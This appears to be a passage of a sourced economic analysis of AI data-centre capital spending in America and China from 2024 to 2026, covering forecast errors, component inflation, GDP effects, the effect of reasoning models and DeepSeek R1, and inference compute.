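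Financial analysts underestimated capex every year. The early forecasts in the table come from *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026), which draws partly on data from Goldman Sachs and FactSet, and the outcomes come from Fitzgerald.

| Year | Early forecast | Later forecast | Outcome | Outcome above early forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $200 billion | – | $251 billion | 25% |
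| 2025 | $253 billion (September 2024) | $280 billion (early 2025) | $416 billion | 65% |
| 2026 | $284 billion (September 2024) | $527 billion (November 2025) | $720–740 billion (company forecasts) | about 157% |

The forecast for 2025 was especially poor because it was barely higher than what the companies actually spent in 2024. A small part of the error comes from differing definitions. For the third quarter of 2025, Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gives $106 billion, about 7% less than Fitzgerald's total. Goldman Sachs reports that analysts expected growth of roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but actual growth exceeded 50% each year. In December 2025, analysts expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026.

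The companies' own forecasts were better but also too low. In early 2025, Amazon expected to spend $105 billion that year and spent 28% more, while Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion and spent 22% more. In October 2024, Amazon had forecast $75 billion for 2024, but it spent $83.9 billion.

In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. It was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, which may explain the pause.

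These errors are evidence against the idea that investors and executives grasped AI's value all at once in 2023. If they had, their later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. Instead, they kept raising their estimates, as people do when they learn gradually or when customers and competitors keep surprising them. Executives may also have forecast low on purpose, since investors often reacted badly to large budgets, but that wouldn't explain why independent analysts made larger errors.

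Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, forecasts data-centre capex worldwide, including spending by smaller cloud companies and governments. In February 2025, it forecast that spending would surpass $1 trillion by 2029 (*Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029*, 2025). Six months later, it raised the 2029 figure to $1.2 trillion (*Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029*, 2025). By early 2026, the firm expected spending to approach $1 trillion that year, as Fibre Systems reported. In March, it forecast that 2026 spending would exceed $1 trillion, three years earlier than it had first predicted. It now expects more than $3 trillion in 2030, nearly double its January forecast (*AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*).

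### How much of the increase is inflation

Part of the growth in 2026 comes from higher prices for the same parts. In April, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion in 2026 and attributed about $25 billion of that to more expensive components, as Gerut reported. The plan was 61% above its 2025 capital spending, but would have been 40% above without the price increases. According to Kindig, Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion to cover memory costs.

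Subtracting both amounts from the four companies' October forecasts lowers 2026 growth from about 75% to 65%. The true effect is probably larger, because Meta also cited component prices and Alphabet buys similar parts. But Microsoft has since lowered its plan to $170 billion, and its $25 billion may have shrunk too.

Memory is the main cause. The bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Kindig cites a forecast that worldwide memory sales will reach $889 billion in 2026, almost ten times their 2023 level. Dell'Oro Group suggested that in the first quarter of 2026 buyers may also have ordered early to avoid later price rises. Early orders would have inflated spending growth relative to demand at the start of the year, although spending grew even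 faster in the third quarter.

The wake-up view would explain scarce parts and rising prices, since everyone would want chips, but a surge in customers or a race between rivals would explain them equally well. New capacity has grown faster than capex since 2024, so a given amount of computing has probably continued to get cheaper despite higher component prices.

### The effect on the American economy

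In 2025 several economists credited AI investment with most of America's economic growth. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of the year. Carpinelli and colleagues checked such claims against the national accounts and found a much smaller effect, mainly because the United States imports so much of the equipment. GDP is

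GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If Microsoft buys a $3 million server rack assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, and American GDP doesn't change. GDP rises when American workers construct the building that houses the rack, or when a customer later pays to use it.

In the first quarter of 2025, investment in technology added more than one percentage point to annualised GDP growth before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. In the next two quarters it added 0.6 and 0.2 points after subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that it accounted for around 20% of growth on average over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters, about four times as much in total.

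These figures cover all information technology, so AI's own share must be smaller. But they count only investment and leave out the services that data centres sell. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the output of technology industries, which accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. The researchers also warn that official statistics may miss some purchases of AI servers by classing them as supplies instead of investment.

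Hyperscaler capex is also a poor measure of AI investment in the United States, because the companies build in many countries. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts American AI investment at $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP. That is about $200 billion less than analysts' forecast for the hyperscalers' capex. The estimate adds other companies' investment but subtracts what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022 and what they build abroad. Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to reach 2.8% of GDP in 2028. Investment in earlier technologies of this kind peaked at 2–5% of GDP.

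## Did reasoning models and cheaper AI lower spending or redirect it?

Company spending was growing by about 70% a year when two new models pushed the cost of using AI in opposite directions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, needed far more compute per answer than earlier models. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 offered similar reasoning at a small fraction of the price. Investors at first thought R1 meant companies would need fewer chips, but within two weeks the largest companies had told them to expect record budgets.

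### Why a reasoned answer costs more

A language model produces text one token, or fragment, at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to work through a problem before it answers. Its developer pays for that computation every time someone asks a question, but pays for training once.

OpenAI and DeepSeek charged about four times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, partly because generating output costs more than processing input. Chips can process all the tokens of a question at the same time, but they generate the answer one token at a time and have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again at each step.

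Suppose someone asks a 500-token question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, answers in 300 tokens, while a reasoning model uses 10,000, most of them to work through the problem. The table applies prices collected by Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, to these token counts.

| Model | Output tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the whole exchange |
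|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | $10.00 | 0.4 cents |
| o1-preview | 10,000 | $60.00 | 61 cents |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10,000 | $2.19 | 2.2 cents |

The o1-preview answer costs 143 times as much as the short one because it is longer and OpenAI charged six times as much per token. If R1 gave both answers, the long one would cost about 24 times as much. The consulting firm Deloitte says long reasoning uses more than 100 times the compute of a simple request, but this estimate comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

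R1 could therefore raise or lower a customer's bill. A customer who switched from o1-preview would pay 27 times less, while one who had been getting short answers from GPT-4o would pay five times more.

Under a subscription, the developer bears the extra cost of long answers. At o1-preview's prices, 33 long answers would use up a $20 monthly fee, although OpenAI's costs were presumably lower than its prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference.

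### The market shocks after R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after early usage figures and outside analyses had spread. Nvidia fell 17.0% and the SOX semiconductor index fell 9.1%.

Investors worried that R1's low cost meant companies had planned to buy too many chips. DeepSeek put the compute cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted its cost claims. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, so the cost of one run is a poor guide to how much compute a lab needs to buy.

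DeepSeek had also published the $5.6 million figure on 27 December, a month before the sell-off, so investors seem to have noticed it only when R1 became popular. This supports the idea that people with money can overlook good evidence for a while, although in this case the evidence led them to sell.

In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models. The table gives Taboga's comparison of share prices around the two releases, starting with the largest fall after R1.

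| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but the largest losses after Kimi K3 were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two rival Chinese labs. Kimi K3 was only 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol to run on a standard set of tests, at $2,437 compared with $3,443. Moonshot charged about half as much per token as OpenAI did, but Kimi K3 produced 130 million tokens on the tests, about twice the median model's 63 million. Taboga concludes that R1 was news about how much compute AI needs, while Kimi K3 was news that the market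 had one more good supplier.

That is a sensible interpretation, but part of the contrast arises because investors could not sell shares in Zhipu AI or MiniMax when R1 was released. Both companies went public in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The smaller fall in Nvidia's shares is better evidence that investors saw the two models differently.

Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a release. They are raw price changes, and both periods fell in earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have offset part of a release's effect as easily as added to it, so the declines don't give an upper limit on that effect.

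### What the companies did with their budgets

None of the four hyperscalers announced a cut after R1. Together they planned to spend up to $320 billion in 2025, compared with $230 billion in 2024, according to GDN Online's *Tech megacaps plan to spend more than $300bn in 2025*.

Meta's plan is weak evidence of R1's effect, because the company had announced its figure of $60–65 billion before the sell-off and kept to it on 29 January (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Alphabet's plan is better evidence, because the company announced it on 4 February, eight days after Nvidia's worst day. The plan was for $75 billion, $17 billion more than analysts had expected, according to Bisnow's *Alphabet Plans $75B In Capex This Year Amid AI Data Center Push*. Alphabet's shares then fell 8% in after-hours trading, so it wasn't simply trying to please investors. Two days later, Amazon said it would keep spending at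 the previous quarter's rate of $26.3 billion, or $105 billion a year (GeekWire).

However, two weeks is a short time to redo a yearly budget, and much of the money was probably already committed. The rest of 2025 is a better test because the companies had ten months to slow down. Their February plans implied that capex would grow by 39%, but it grew by 66%.

The executives had an interest in defending their plans, but Zuckerberg acknowledged that it was "way too early" to know what R1 meant for capex (Constellation Research, *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*). He also argued that Meta could use any compute it saved in training to give users better answers (*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta isn’t worried about DeepSeek*).

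Alphabet had a simpler reason to keep building. Its finance chief said it had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity, according to Data Center Dynamics. Suppose a cloud company can serve 100 customers but 150 want to buy. If more efficient models let it serve 130 with the same chips, 20 are still waiting, so the company has no reason to cancel a data centre.

### When cheaper AI raises total spending

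Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that companies don't spend less on technology overall when a component gets cheaper, because they start building things they couldn't afford before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. It depends on a condition:

total spending = price per token × number of tokens

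If the price per token falls to a tenth, customers have to use more than ten times as many tokens for total spending to rise. A customer moving from o1-preview to R1 would have to use more than 27 times as many.

Chip purchases depend on the compute used per token, which may fall by less than the price. Suppose the price per token falls tenfold because efficiency improves fivefold and thinner profit margins halve the price again. If usage grows sevenfold, customers spend 30% less on AI, but the industry needs 40% more compute. A price war can therefore hurt AI labs while increasing demand for Nvidia's chips.

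The clearest usage figures come from OpenRouter, where weekly traffic rose 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% to 23%, but traffic to those models still grew almost 40-fold.

Usage on this scale probably raised spending more than the shift to cheaper models lowered it. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models cost $0.23. At those prices, weekly spending would have risen from about $1 million to $13 million even if customers had used only closed models at the start and only open models at the end. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, though, so they may respond to prices more than most companies do.

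The labs' revenue supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Over a similar period, the price of reaching a given level of performance kept falling, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level (Epoch AI). Customers can hardly have used 900 times as much AI of the same quality, so they must mostly have spent the savings on better models and longer tasks.

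Taboga calls the growth in Nvidia's revenue after R1 "Jevons paradox in practice", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Models also became much more capable in those 18 months, and companies learned how to use them. Spending might have grown just as much, or more, if prices had stayed the same. Usage grew faster than prices fell, but the record doesn't show that lower prices were the main cause.

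### The case that cheaper AI lowers spending

The condition may not hold forever, because some uses of AI have natural limits. A company that summarises 10,000 customer calls a month won't summarise 100,000 just because the price has dropped. If most uses become like this, each fall in cost will reduce spending.

Customers also seem to want smaller bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies as in a "sticker shock" phase, and Sam Altman called their concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. When the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with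 DeepSeek.

These complaints also show that bills had been rising, as the Jevons argument predicts. They are more worrying for particular labs than for AI spending as a whole. Anthropic's revenue can grow while prices fall only if its usage grows faster than prices drop, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Customers who switch to a Chinese model don't help Anthropic pay for the data centres it has ordered. A cloud company might then have to cancel construction even while the world was using more AI than ever.

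Moonshot, however, stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3, a model published for anyone to download, because it didn't have enough compute to serve more customers.

### How much compute goes to inference

If reasoning models have redirected spending, inference should take a growing share of compute. OpenAI's accounts only partly show this. Epoch AI estimates from leaked investor documents that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and $5 billion on compute for research and training. For 2025, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites audited accounts that list what OpenAI paid Microsoft for each purpose. The table also includes the split for Anthropic given earlier.

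| | Serving customers | Research and training | Share for serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5.0 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $6.0 billion | $10.6 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion | $9.7 billion | 20% |

OpenAI's spending on inference more than tripled in a year, but its research compute also doubled. Inference's share of compute spending may have fallen again since then. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference, which would be 28% of that. The sources define inference differently, so a change of a few percentage points means little. Sacra's figure for 2025, for example, is $8.4 billion, more than OpenAI's entire audited cost of revenue. But according to all of the sources, OpenAI spends most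 of its compute on building new models.

Estimates of inference's share of AI compute worldwide vary. Deloitte says it was a third in 2023 and half in 2025, and expects two-thirds in 2026. Its source is an article by Rodrigo Liang, who runs the inference chip seller SambaNova. S&P Global wrote in March 2026 that training still used more compute than inference, but that inference would overtake it by the end of the decade. Inference's share could well be higher worldwide than at OpenAI, because OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI), and many other companies run models without training large ones.

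Token use has grown much faster than spending. By May 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, about ten times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Alphabet's capital spending only roughly doubled over the same year. Many of Google's tokens probably come from short search summaries, which smaller models can write with less compute, so compute has grown much less than token counts.

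Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world could produce. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, around 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, 6 billion if requests contained 25,000, and 500 million if they contained 128,000. AI agents often work with long documents and large amounts of code, so they use far more capacity per token than chatbots.

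Epoch AI put the growth in this capacity at 3.4-fold a year and the growth in demand at about tenfold. If demand starts at a sixth of capacity, the time until it catches up is

ln 6 / ln(10 / 3.4) = 1.7 years

or about 20 months. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it would take about 28 months. Both results depend on the starting point, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and the tenfold growth includes tokens from small, cheap models.

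Purchases of specialised chips are another sign of a shift. Deloitte expected sales of chips designed for inference to grow from more than $20 billion in 2025 to at least $50 billion in 2026. Microsoft introduced one, the Maia 200, in January 2026, and OpenAI partnered with the chip maker Cerebras. But Deloitte expected companies to spend at least $200 billion on general AI chips, which can handle both training and inference. Amazon seems to have folded its inference chip, Inferentia, into Trainium3, which also handles training. A company that isn't sure how it will divide its compute between the two has good reason to prefer a chip that can do both.

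### Inference inside training

Labs also use inference to train models. To train a reasoning model by trial and error, a lab has it attempt the same problems many times and rewards the correct answers. In each attempt, the model generates text just as it would for a user. If a lab gives a model 100,000 problems and 64 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes 64 billion tokens. That is as much text as 6.4 million customer answers of the same length, but the lab records the cost as research and earns nothing from it directly.

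Labs also use finished models to do research. According to Epoch AI, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026.

Part of the disagreement about inference's share may come from how these tokens are classified. An engineer who measures what chips are doing would count them as inference, while an accountant would count them as research. The distinction also matters for the customer view of budgets, because only the inference that customers use is evidence of demand. Reasoning models have increased both customer and research inference, and a lab can keep its chips fully occupied with research inference for as long as investors will pay for it.

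### A new surge or one already under way

Reasoning models can't have started the surge. By the time o1 came out in September 2024, the hyperscalers had already spent or committed most of that year's much larger budgets. After adjusting for higher component prices, their capex has since grown at about the same rate as before. If o1 or R1 had set off a second surge, growth should have been visibly faster by 2026, when data centres ordered in late 2024 were filling with chips.

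Such steady growth is still remarkable because a slowdown was plausible. According to Deloitte, by 2024 ten times as much training data might make a model only slightly better. Without another way to improve their models, labs would have found it harder to justify ever larger orders. Reasoning gave them a new use for compute in training and led to coding agents that businesses would pay for by the token.

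Reasoning models probably sustained an existing boom in AI spending that might otherwise have slowed. The evidence is circumstantial. Cloud companies were already short of capacity in late 2024 and might have kept building at the same pace to serve ordinary chatbots.

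## Did China respond in the same way?

China's largest technology companies raised their capital spending sharply in 2024, as the American hyperscalers did, but from a much lower level. The two countries diverged in 2025, when American capital spending grew by 66% while spending at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, grew by only 3% because the company couldn't get enough chips. China is therefore a useful test of whether money or hardware limits an AI boom.

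### The 2017 plan and AlphaGo

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the industry.

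| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

These are targets for what companies would produce, so nobody should read the 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) as a government budget.

Many accounts say that AlphaGo prompted the plan, an idea that the investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, 16 months before the plan, is a more plausible influence than its victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, which Kai-Fu Lee called China's "Sputnik moment". The plan came out less than two months after the Ke Jie match, which is very little time to write a national strategy.

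AI was already part of Chinese policy in early 2016. The government's earlier three-year AI plan, published that May, carried out State Council guidelines from 2015, according to CSET's translation, *Internet+ Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The White House also published reports on AI policy in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials a rival's strategy to respond to. AlphaGo probably helped officials who already wanted an AI plan argue for a more ambitious one.

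Estimates of Chinese government spending on AI were often far too high. A speaker at a US Air Force event had put China's AI spending at $12 billion and expected at least $70 billion by 2020, according to SCMP's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated that public investment in AI research and development was a few billion dollars in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure because the data were sparse, but were more confident that spending was below tens of billions a year. The American government was planning to spend nearly $1 billion a year on AI research. China may well have been spending more, but the American figure excludes defence, so the two aren't directly comparable.

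### Chatbots first, data centres later

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had the same reason as Google to fear ChatGPT. It unveiled its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Baidu showed recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and its shares fell that day. Ernie Bot did not open to the public until 31 August, when the government approved the first group of chatbots for general use.

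Dozens of other companies released models that year, in what the Chinese press called the "war of a hundred models". Research institutes under the science ministry had counted 79 large language models by late May. Most of these can't have cost much, because a company could train a small model or adapt another developer's published model.

Capital spending rose later. The table shows it in billions of yuan, at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar. Tencent's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and Alibaba's figure for its latest full year comes from NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*. Earlier figures for both companies come from their annual accounts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, so its figures are press estimates. The 2024 estimate comes from Silicon UK's *ByteDance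 Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*, and the 2025 estimate from SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025).

| Year | Tencent | Alibaba (year from April) | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 18 | about 34 | – |
| 2023 | about 24 | about 32 | – |
| 2024 | 76.8 | about 86 | about 80 |
| 2025 | 79.2 | about 126 | about 150 |
| 2026 | 134 (April–September) | 118 (April–September) | 200 (plan) |

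Baidu spends much less. Its capex in the second quarter of 2026 was 11.4 billion yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Tencent's spending varied widely between quarters, which its yearly totals don't show. It spent 36.6 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, only 13.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported the last figure as a 527% rise from a year earlier, but that earlier quarter was unusually weak. The 81.4 billion was slightly more than double what Tencent spent in the last quarter of 2024.

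### Why spending was low at first

Chinese companies could have afforded to spend more. In March 2024 Tencent (2024) announced that it would more than double its share buybacks, to over HK$100 billion. Its accounts show that it spent about 102 billion yuan on its own shares that year, a third more than its capex. Tencent could have paid for more data centres by buying back fewer shares, if its managers had wanted them and had been able to get the chips to fill them.

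American export controls are the most common explanation for the low spending. The United States first restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, but new rules a year later blocked sales of those too.

The timing of the export controls doesn't fit the first part of the lag, however. Tencent's capex fell from about 33 billion yuan in 2021 to 18 billion in 2022, but the controls covered less than three months of 2022. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's weaker chips for most of 2023.

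Controls don't necessarily reduce spending either. Suppose a company wants the computing power of 1,000 top chips, which would cost $30 million at $30,000 each. If it can legally buy only chips with a fifth of the computing power for $12,000 each, it needs 5,000 of them and spends $60 million. But if suppliers can deliver only 1,000 of the weaker chips, it spends $12 million and gets a fifth of the computing power it wanted. Controls therefore lower a company's budget only when the permitted chips are scarce too.

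Weak demand for cloud services explains 2022 and 2023 better. Tencent's revenue grew by only 1% in the last quarter of 2022, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2022*, and Alibaba's cloud revenue shrank slightly in early 2023. Companies with stagnant sales have little reason to add servers. Demand had recovered by the first half of 2024, when Alibaba's AI servers were running at full capacity and its capex rose 123%, to 23 billion yuan, according to BTW Media's *China's big tech boosts AI spending amid US limits*.

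The effect of regulation is harder to separate from that of demand. The government had spent more than two years disciplining its technology companies, and in 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Managers who feared further penalties may have preferred to keep cash. BTW Media reported that regulatory concerns were still holding back spending at Tencent and Baidu in 2024, although Tencent's capex nearly tripled in the first half of that year. The approval rules for chatbots probably also delayed demand. American executives saw ChatGPT's popularity almost at once, but Baidu couldn't measure public interest in Ernie Bot until nine months after ChatGPT's launch.

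Weak demand and regulation were therefore probably the main limits until late 2023. Chip supply became more important once companies wanted to build.

### What changed after DeepSeek

In February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba announced it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Caixin Global's *What Opportunities Arise From Alibaba and Tencent's Comprehensive Expansion Into AI* (2025) described this as a record for a private Chinese company in this field, and more than Alibaba's total capital spending over the previous decade. Alibaba's managers evidently didn't share American investors' short-lived view that R1 was a reason to spend less.

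Alibaba may have been responding to more than R1. China's leaders also met prominent entrepreneurs that month, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the founders of Alibaba and Tencent. The meeting suggested that the government now wanted private technology companies to invest, which may have made Alibaba's announcement easier.

The surge began before R1. Tencent spent its 36.6 billion yuan in the quarter before R1's release. Capex at China's four main cloud companies tripled between the end of 2023 and the second quarter of 2025, according to a Jefferies report described by zhangxinyue (2025), and more than half of that period came before R1. R1 probably gave companies a reason to keep building by convincing them that Chinese models were good enough to attract many users.

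Alibaba has since spent faster than it promised. Its plan averages about 127 billion yuan a year. It spent close to that in the year to March 2026, then another 118 billion in the next six months. Halfway through the three years, its capital spending had reached about 64% of the pledge, although some of it went on things other than AI and cloud computing. Alibaba attributed the latest increase partly to higher component prices and the timing of its purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

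ByteDance first planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, then raised the figure to 200 billion, or about $30 billion, according to NextFin News. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that the company was discussing more than twice that amount. ByteDance's 2025 profit of about $50 billion could cover much of the spending.

NextFin News called the spending a "survival game" in which each company fears what happens if AI pays off only for its rivals. That describes ByteDance and Tencent fairly well. Alibaba has better evidence of demand, since its revenue from AI products has at least doubled year over year in each of the last 13 quarters. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, still says capex has to come before growth, and he expects AI computing equipment to pay for itself within three years (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*).

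Baidu fits the customer view best. Its managers said in November 2026 that they would invest where demand was clear and limit spending based on customer orders and the time needed to recover the money, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. Revenue from renting out AI chips had almost tripled in a year, but Baidu's total revenue had fallen by 1%, so it could less easily afford a mistake.

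AI labs have begun to raise money on the stock market as well. Zhipu AI and MiniMax raised a little over $1 billion between them when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot AI was considering a listing at a valuation of about $30 billion after it released Kimi K3, according to Taboga. Alibaba raised far more than Zhipu and MiniMax did when it sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August 2026. Most of the money for Chinese AI still comes from companies that made their money in shopping, games and advertising.

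### State money and idle data centres

The Chinese government supports AI through several channels, and the headline figure for each means something different.

The largest is the national semiconductor fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. Its third round, in May 2024, had registered capital of 344 billion yuan. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have agreed to pay in, often over many years. Six state banks promised 114 billion yuan of it and said they expected to pay within ten years. If all the shareholders paid evenly over ten years, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan a year, less than half of what Tencent spent in the third quarter of 2026. The fund also supports the whole chip industry, so only part of the money helps AI.

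In January 2025 the government set up a separate AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan. The semiconductor fund is one of its backers, so adding the two totals would count some of the money twice. Local governments also invest in AI companies, and ITIF, an American technology policy institute, found that this money was especially useful in regions that private investors tend to overlook.

Cities also hand out computing vouchers, which pay part of a start-up's bill for renting compute. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they were typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. At American rental prices, the larger sum would rent a rack of 72 modern AI chips for 10 to 16 days. Vouchers can help a small company test a product, but they won't pay for training a leading model. A city may spend less than it announces, because it pays only when start-ups use the vouchers.

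The clearest record of spending is for local computing centres. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The 2024 total was only a third of Tencent's capex that year.

Much of this capacity then stood idle, though the available figures are rough. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centres were using only 20–30% of their computing power, and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months. MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80% of newly built capacity was unused.

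Data centres can sit idle during a chip shortage. Many local centres were small or far from customers, and their owners had expected to rent them out for training, but demand was moving to inference. A company that needs thousands of identical chips in one building can't use a few hundred in each of 20 cities instead. Local officials could raise money for a data centre much more easily than they could find good chips and customers for it.

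### Size and timing compared with America

The table compares Chinese and American spending at three points. The Chinese figure for 2024 comes from GZERO Media's *China spends big on AI* and the American one from BTW Media. The middle row comes from Jefferies, and the last from the companies' own results.

| Period | Chinese companies | American companies | China as a share of America |
|---|---|---|---|
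| January–June 2024 | $7 billion (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu) | $106 billion | 7% |
| 12 months to mid-2025 | $45 billion (four cloud companies) | $291 billion | 15% |
| July–September 2026 | $20 billion (Alibaba, Tencent) | $210 billion | 9% |

The rows cover different companies, so they don't show a trend. ByteDance, which may be the biggest spender, appears only in the middle row. Alibaba and Tencent's combined capex rose from about 6% of the four hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later.

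Forecasters seem to have underestimated China's spending as well. Goldman Sachs expected the leading Chinese internet companies to invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15–20% of the American total. Alibaba and Tencent's spending from April to September, plus ByteDance's plan for the full year, already comes to about $67 billion. That total excludes Baidu and the other half of the year for Alibaba and Tencent. Another Goldman Sachs projection put four companies' spending at $84 billion by 2027, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's Internet giants commit $84B to AI infrastructure by 2027*. At the latest quarter's pace, Alibaba and Tencent alone would nearly reach that amount.

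Capex also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance spends billions of dollars a year leasing overseas data centres, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. So export controls moved some of the companies' spending from capex to rent.

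### Money or chips

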